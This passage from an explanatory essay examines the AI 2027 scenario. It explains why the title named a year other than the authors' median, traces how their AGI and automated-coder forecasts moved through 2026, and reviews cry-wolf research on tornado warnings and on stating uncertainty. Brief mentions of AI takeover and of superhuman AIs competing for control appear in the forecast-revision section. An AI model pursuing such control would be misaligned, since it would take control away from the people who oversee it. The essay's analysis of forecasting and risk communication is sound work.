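Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2027 when the group began the first draft in January 2024. The group defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025. Lifland says his own median was 2031 at publication.

On the day of the launch, Alexander explained the choice of year in *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that the team had kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly.

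Someone who read only the scenario's website could easily have missed the longer medians. Its introduction calls the story "our best guess", and the authors added a paragraph about the medians only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. They did hedge in their preface, where they called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

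### Median, mode and range

The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A range gives an early date and a late one, often the dates by which that chance reaches 10% and 90%.

These can be very far apart. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in each year that it has not yet happened. The chance that it comes in the first year is 10%. To come in the second year it must first fail to come in the first, so the chance is 90% of 10%, or 9%. In general:

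chance that it comes in year *n* = 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × 10%

The first year is therefore the mode, even though there is nothing special about it. The chance that the event hasn't happened is 53% after six years and 48% after seven, so the median falls in the seventh year. That chance is still 35% after ten years and doesn't fall below 10% until the 22nd.

Someone who names the first year, which is the most likely one, will seem wrong nine times in ten even if the forecast is perfect, and every miss will be because the year named was too early. Naming the seventh year has only about a 5% chance of being exactly right, but the event is about as likely to come before that year as after it.

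If the first year passes quietly, the same reasoning applies from the second, and the mode and median both move one year later. A perfect forecaster would keep postponing the date for as long as nothing happened, much as Good did, so the postponements alone don't show bad judgement. Thirty quiet years would suggest it, though, because a true 10% chance each year would produce a run that long only 4% of the time.

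The authors' forecasts are less regular than this, but they also have a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the mode.

Lifland pointed out that a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. Yet the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%. A story written this way is therefore unrealistically smooth, and Lifland thought the scenario should probably have included more surprises.

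### How the estimates moved

The AI 2027 forecasts track several milestones, which makes their revisions hard to follow. An "automated coder" is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. A "superhuman AI researcher" comes later, when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. AGI, as the forecasts define it, comes later still.

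| Date of estimate | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 | later |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | later |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | little change |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 (was late 2029) | moved about as much | earlier |
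| August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | earlier |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | earlier |

Criticism probably caused part of the first delay. The original model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. The authors gave a 45% chance that each doubling of this length would take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the length becomes infinite after five years. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, objected that no data supported this assumption and found several mistakes.

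Lifland, posting on a forum as elifland, defended the assumption but accepted some of the corrections and awarded titotal $500. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly move the authors' median, then edited this to say it might. His own median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model.

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. *The Guardian* covered the revision under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

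The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It complained that *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. It said that *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Mirror* had compared the old forecast's most likely year with a new figure based on median assumptions. These four had also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo, because the website showed Lifland's by default.

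Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but anyone who measured from the year in the title would wrongly have found a delay of about three and a half. In the example with the 10% chance, the same mistake would produce a six-year delay, from the first year to the seventh, even though the forecaster had not changed his mind. The newspapers were still right that the dates had moved later, and the group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently.

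The next three revisions went the other way. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that coding agents had improved faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of task AI could handle was doubling every four months, not every five and a half.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain over their unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would be equivalent to working 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median, which also drew on other evidence, was six months earlier.

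Lifland was much less sure. He gave a 10% chance that coding would be automated by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of Anthropic's progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

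The next day Wennerberg reported the forecast with its condition, but described the researcher as only matching an employee of an AI company, which is less demanding than the authors' definition. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in a round-up of reactions titled *Quickly, There's No Time*, described other people who had moved their dates earlier, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. The round-up also had a section on the many sceptics.

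The revisions went both ways, which is a good sign, since a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. Their size is less reassuring, because in August even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%. Either the model's forecast was overconfident or METR's estimate is too high. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

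### What the scenario got right about 2025 and 2026

The forecasters have graded their own predictions twice. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the story. At that rate, the 21 months between publication and January 2027 would become 32, and the intelligence explosion would begin in late 2027. They had an interest in a good grade, but they published the underlying figures and preferred the 65% figure to the 75% produced by another way of averaging.

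AI 2027 was most wrong about a standard test of programming, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario was broadly right that AI agents would appear, impress people and struggle to find widespread use.

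By August 2026 the forecasters put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. It counted the next section, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or given them enough computing power. The forecasters were roughly right about how far Chinese models would lag. The scenario put the gap at six months, and by one measure it was about four. Their biggest error was expecting the public to name AI as an important issue much more often than it did.

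AI 2027 also has one clear leader, with its competitors three to nine months behind. At the start of 2026 several companies were competing for first place, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a different scenario, with two rivals only a month behind. David Sacks had emphasized this close race when he declared the doomers wrong in 2025, and on this point he was right about AI 2027.

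The August grading came too early to assess the section on late 2026, which describes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington, a stock market up 30% on the year, and the Pentagon quietly beginning to contract with the leading company. The Pentagon did sign with OpenAI in 2026, but only after a very public quarrel with Anthropic.

The authors interpret METR's work as showing that the speed-up from AI in November was five months ahead of the scenario. If they are right, actual progress was behind the scenario on most measures but ahead on AI speed-up, the measure that drives the plot.

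### Should they have named a year?

The scenario attracted far more attention than its authors expected. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland thinks the title helped focus people on dates more than the authors had anticipated, and that many readers rightly came to believe AGI could arrive soon. Others fixated on 2027 itself, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

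One objector on the forum couldn't see why AI 2027 used that year when its authors' medians were 2028 and 2031, and thought 2029 or 2030 would have made more sense. The objector found picking the most likely year "a bit disingenuous". Lifland replied that the most likely year is fine if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about the choice. He said the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have been a lot of work. He later added that it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's. He gave some weight to showing that things could get crazy very soon, but said that choosing a title that would spread was not an explicit aim.

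Lifland's rule is sensible, and it would forbid naming the first year in the example above, which ends at the 10th percentile. AI 2027 seems to meet the rule's first requirement, since Alexander's description puts the story at about the 20th percentile. It does less well on openness, because the website went so long without the paragraph on medians.

Another defence is that concrete predictions let people see later who was right. They do, and the grading would have been impossible without them. But those predictions are in the text and footnotes, so readers could have checked them just as well without a year in the title.

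People remember 2027 as a deadline. In a discussion of *My AI predictions for 2027*, a critic imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right. An AI 2027 co-author replied that all the co-authors agreed that timelines were longer than 2027.

That reply no longer works, because in November 2026 the authors did predict a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. Their title, which said that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", was again more definite than the text. They now have more credibility to lose. Suppose a listener puts equal trust in an author who said 65% and a sceptic who said 5%. If 2028 arrives without AI that can automate all white-collar work, her confidence in the author should fall from 50% to 27%. If the author had said 35%, it should fall only to 41%.

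The forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, but its authors want companies and governments to do so. If they succeed, 2027 may pass uneventfully, and critics may still count the forecast as wrong, as people did with warnings about the millennium bug.

Wennerberg objects more to the scenario's vividness than to its date. He quotes its account of the biological weapons, in which drones mop up the survivors, and suspects that people who write such things find the apocalypse a little bit fun. Lifland defends the story form by arguing that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that more people read it to the end.

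*AI 2040*, which the group published next, in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, so the year in its title is a goal and not a forecast. Anyone who compared only the two titles could conclude that the group had pushed its prediction back by thirteen years, even though its estimates were getting earlier.

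## What research on false alarms and stated uncertainty shows

When Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", he assumed that people respond less to a warning after earlier ones have proved false. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. They still cite *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, as evidence that false alarms make people less willing to act. Much of the later research has used laboratory alarms or weather warnings, because researchers can count how many were false.

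### How researchers measure the effect

In a typical laboratory study, people work on a task while alarms interrupt them, and researchers record how often they respond. Bliss and colleagues (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were real. People in such experiments tend to match their responses to the odds, so they answer about a quarter of the alarms if they think a quarter are real. This works badly, because if 25 of 100 alarms are real, someone who answers 25 at random will catch only about six real ones. She would do better to answer every alarm if missing an emergency is serious enough, and none otherwise.

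Outside the laboratory, weather forecasters use the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that the event does not follow:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hits)

Suppose a county gets 20 tornado warnings over several years and a tornado follows five of them. The false alarm ratio is 15/20, or 75%, which is close to the actual figure for the United States. If two more tornadoes strike without warning, the ratio stays the same, although forecasters caught only five of the seven tornadoes. Forecasters can therefore lower the ratio by warning less often, but they will miss more tornadoes. American forecasters had done something like this by 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

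### What people do about tornado warnings

The best-known evidence for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory comes from tornado deaths and injuries. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average place and a fairly bad one), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, depending on the area and period used to calculate the ratio.

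These are large effects, but casualty figures don't show who heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the analysis left out.

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked false alarms to lower trust in the National Weather Service, which issues tornado warnings, and lower trust to less willingness to act on a hypothetical future warning. Tornadoes that struck without a warning also lowered trust, so forecasters can't protect their credibility just by withholding warnings. The researchers asked people what they would do, and people may act differently in a real storm.

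For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in 17 places, within a month of a storm or a warning there, and asked what they had done. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of these areas. After the researchers allowed for other factors, the official ratio didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were.

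The local false-alarm ratio did predict people's behaviour, however. For every ten percentage points higher the ratio was, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower, which would reduce an even chance of acting to 45%. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were 39% lower. Strangely, people seemed to react to a record they hadn't noticed.

Four years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found almost the opposite in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. On average, respondents in two of the surveys guessed that 39% of their local warnings were false, while the true average was about 87%. As in the earlier study, the guesses didn't correlate with the true ratios. But this time the true ratio didn't predict whether people had taken protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more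 common were slightly more likely to have acted.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the conflict. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, the odds of acting were 3% to 6% higher for every ten-point rise in the official ratio. Those increases are too small to distinguish from zero, but the margins of error make an 18% fall unlikely.

The more likely cause is the design of the earlier study. Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people in only 17 places, so the official ratio could take at most 17 values, and everyone in one place was describing the same storm. Some of these storms produced violent tornadoes, while those in Denver and Tulsa produced none. If the places with high ratios happened to have milder storms, people there had less reason to shelter, whatever they thought of earlier warnings.

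The later surveys have problems too. They relied on people's memories of what they did in a past storm, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. People who noticed more false alarms acted more often, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely and take shelter every time remember the warnings that turned out to be false.

Lim and colleagues concluded that a forecaster who is undecided about a warning should issue it. Their respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning. But 44% said they would be more critical of the next warning, so some must have agreed with both.

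People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them mentioned lies. People who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. Trust may therefore affect how many false alarms people think they have heard, as well as being affected by that number.

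### Fewer false alarms or a stated probability

In an experiment, researchers can control who gets which warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play a computer game in which they managed a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of game money, while leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20% (1,000 ÷ 5,000).

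A computer program advised most of the players when to salt. The researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program recommended salting, and some players were also shown that chance. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The table gives players' average trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Program advises salt from | Nights with that advice | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice alone | Trust, advice with probability |
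|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Players generally trusted the forecasts more when there were fewer false alarms, which is a moderate cry-wolf effect. At the 40% threshold, the program missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and players followed its advice less than at 20% or 30%.

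LeClerc and Joslyn then compared two ways of improving on the 20% threshold. Raising it to 30% made no clear difference to players' trust, the quality of their decisions or how often they took the advice. Keeping it at 20% and showing the probability improved their decisions and made them follow the advice more. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Raising the threshold cut the false alarm ratio only from 64% to 60%, so the comparison isn't quite fair to that method, and a much larger cut might have worked better.

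*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), a press release reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, reported that "the public" was more likely to trust and comply with warnings that gave a probability. The study tested 354 students playing a game, which is limited evidence for a claim about the public, but other work supports it. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people understood a warning better and trusted it more when it included the chance of a tornado than when it only outlined the area at risk.

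An earlier experiment with the road game, which is closer to the case of a forecaster who has failed, gave some players poor forecasts first and better ones later. Their trust didn't recover when the forecasts improved. Players who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more than players who saw only a single temperature, even when the forecasts were poor.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, measured how much each wrong forecast reduced credibility. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking the loss of 100 tokens. They knew the loss would happen about half the time. If avoiding the risk costs 75 tokens, a player who knows only this rate should normally gamble, so a forecast is most useful when it gives her reason to pay. Players who saw the probability of a loss paid in 88% of the rounds in which they should have, while players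 who got only a recommendation did so in 62%.

Bolton and Katok estimated that each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds that a player would abandon the usual choice when the forecast called for it, by about 5% for players who saw a probability and about 9% for those who got only a recommendation. Recommendations alone worked slightly better when the usual choice was right, and players who got both kinds of forecast did nearly as well as the better group in each situation. In a second study, they explained to players how they worked out the recommendation, but this did not work as well as giving the probability.

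These results fit the earlier calculation of how trust changes after a miss. The advice "you should pay" seems wrong if no loss follows, while the forecast "there is an 80% chance of a loss" allows for that outcome.

### Ranges and vague caveats

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

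In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text said only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were out of work. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Readers then rated their trust on a seven-point scale, with these averages across the three topics:

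| Version of the text | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically clear effect on either kind of trust. The vague caveat lowered both, but it didn't lower trust in the source when the researchers repeated the test. Readers' existing opinions affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

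Unlike unemployment figures, AI timelines are about the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied estimates of both the present and the future during the Covid-19 pandemic. They showed 10,519 people in twelve countries a figure for how many older patients needed hospital care, and 2,309 people in Britain estimates of current or future deaths. Giving a numerical range again had very little effect on trust, even for future deaths, while a vague caveat could lower trust in both the number and its source.

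However, Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. A 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes older research on health risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

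A fall in trust can also be the right response, since people should trust a number less when it is less certain. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the range for unemployment, but readers didn't find the number noticeably more uncertain. Someone who gives a wide range may therefore keep her audience's trust without their noticing how wide it is. Many readers of AI 2027 seem to have made a similar mistake by remembering only the year.

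### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments used a warning about AI, so none tested what happens to trust when an AI deadline passes. They can only suggest what to expect, and some differences between AI warnings and weather warnings could make a false alarm more damaging to trust, while others could make it less damaging.

Some of the differences should weaken the cry-wolf effect for AI. Lim and colleagues surveyed people in counties with about 13 tornado warnings in five years, where residents could soon tell whether a tornado had come. Players in the laboratory saw the results of 60 or 100 forecasts in one sitting. Few people have heard that many dated forecasts about AI, and some of those forecasts take decades to resolve. Many of the best-known warnings give no date by which they could be proved wrong, although listeners may still get tired of them.

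A false alarm may do more damage when the danger is unfamiliar. After a mistaken tornado warning, people may doubt the forecaster, but they still believe in tornadoes. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so a failed forecast could make people doubt the danger itself. People also have a stronger motive to look for reasons not to comply with a warning about AI, because pausing development could cost companies billions of dollars, while sheltering from a tornado takes up part of an evening.

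The tornado studies can't show how often listeners blame one speaker for another's failed prediction, because a single agency issues America's tornado warnings, while warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another. The studies do show that people can be badly wrong about a forecaster's record. People who already distrust AI companies or campaigners might believe they have heard many false alarms even if few forecasts have failed. That would fit the experience of Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who looked for the predictions behind the charge of crying wolf and couldn't find them.

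The advice to state a number probably applies to warnings about AI too. But the probabilities in the games were accurate, and players had many rounds to learn this. Nobody can check in the same way whether an AI researcher's 10% chance of extinction is accurate, so giving the number may protect her credibility less. It should still protect it better than saying that AI could be dangerous and nobody knows when, which is close to the vague caveat that did worst in the experiments on trust.

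Bolton and Katok's game also suggests giving the probability and the recommendation together. Most people who warn about AI want governments or companies to change course, and flat recommendations did badly at persuading players to do that. But listeners given only a probability may not know that a chance as low as 10% can justify action. Someone could say that she sees a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and thinks this justifies independent safety tests. If the ten years pass without a catastrophe, people can still judge whether the tests were worth their cost.

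Researchers could test how a missed AI deadline affects readers without waiting for a new one. They could show everyone the same argument that advanced AI is dangerous and tell some readers, chosen at random, that its author had once made a prediction that failed to come true by its stated date. Among those readers, they could vary whether the author had been certain of the date or had given it a 30% chance. They would then ask everyone how much they trust the author, believe in the danger and support a particular law. This would separate the effect of the missed date from the effect of certainty, which the historical cases can't do. About 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fairly small difference.

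Whatever such a test found, waiting to be surer before giving a warning is risky. In the road game, a freezing night without a warning could cost the player $5,000, but the player could continue afterward, which would be impossible after human extinction. People who fear extinction therefore have good reason to speak while they still think it unlikely.
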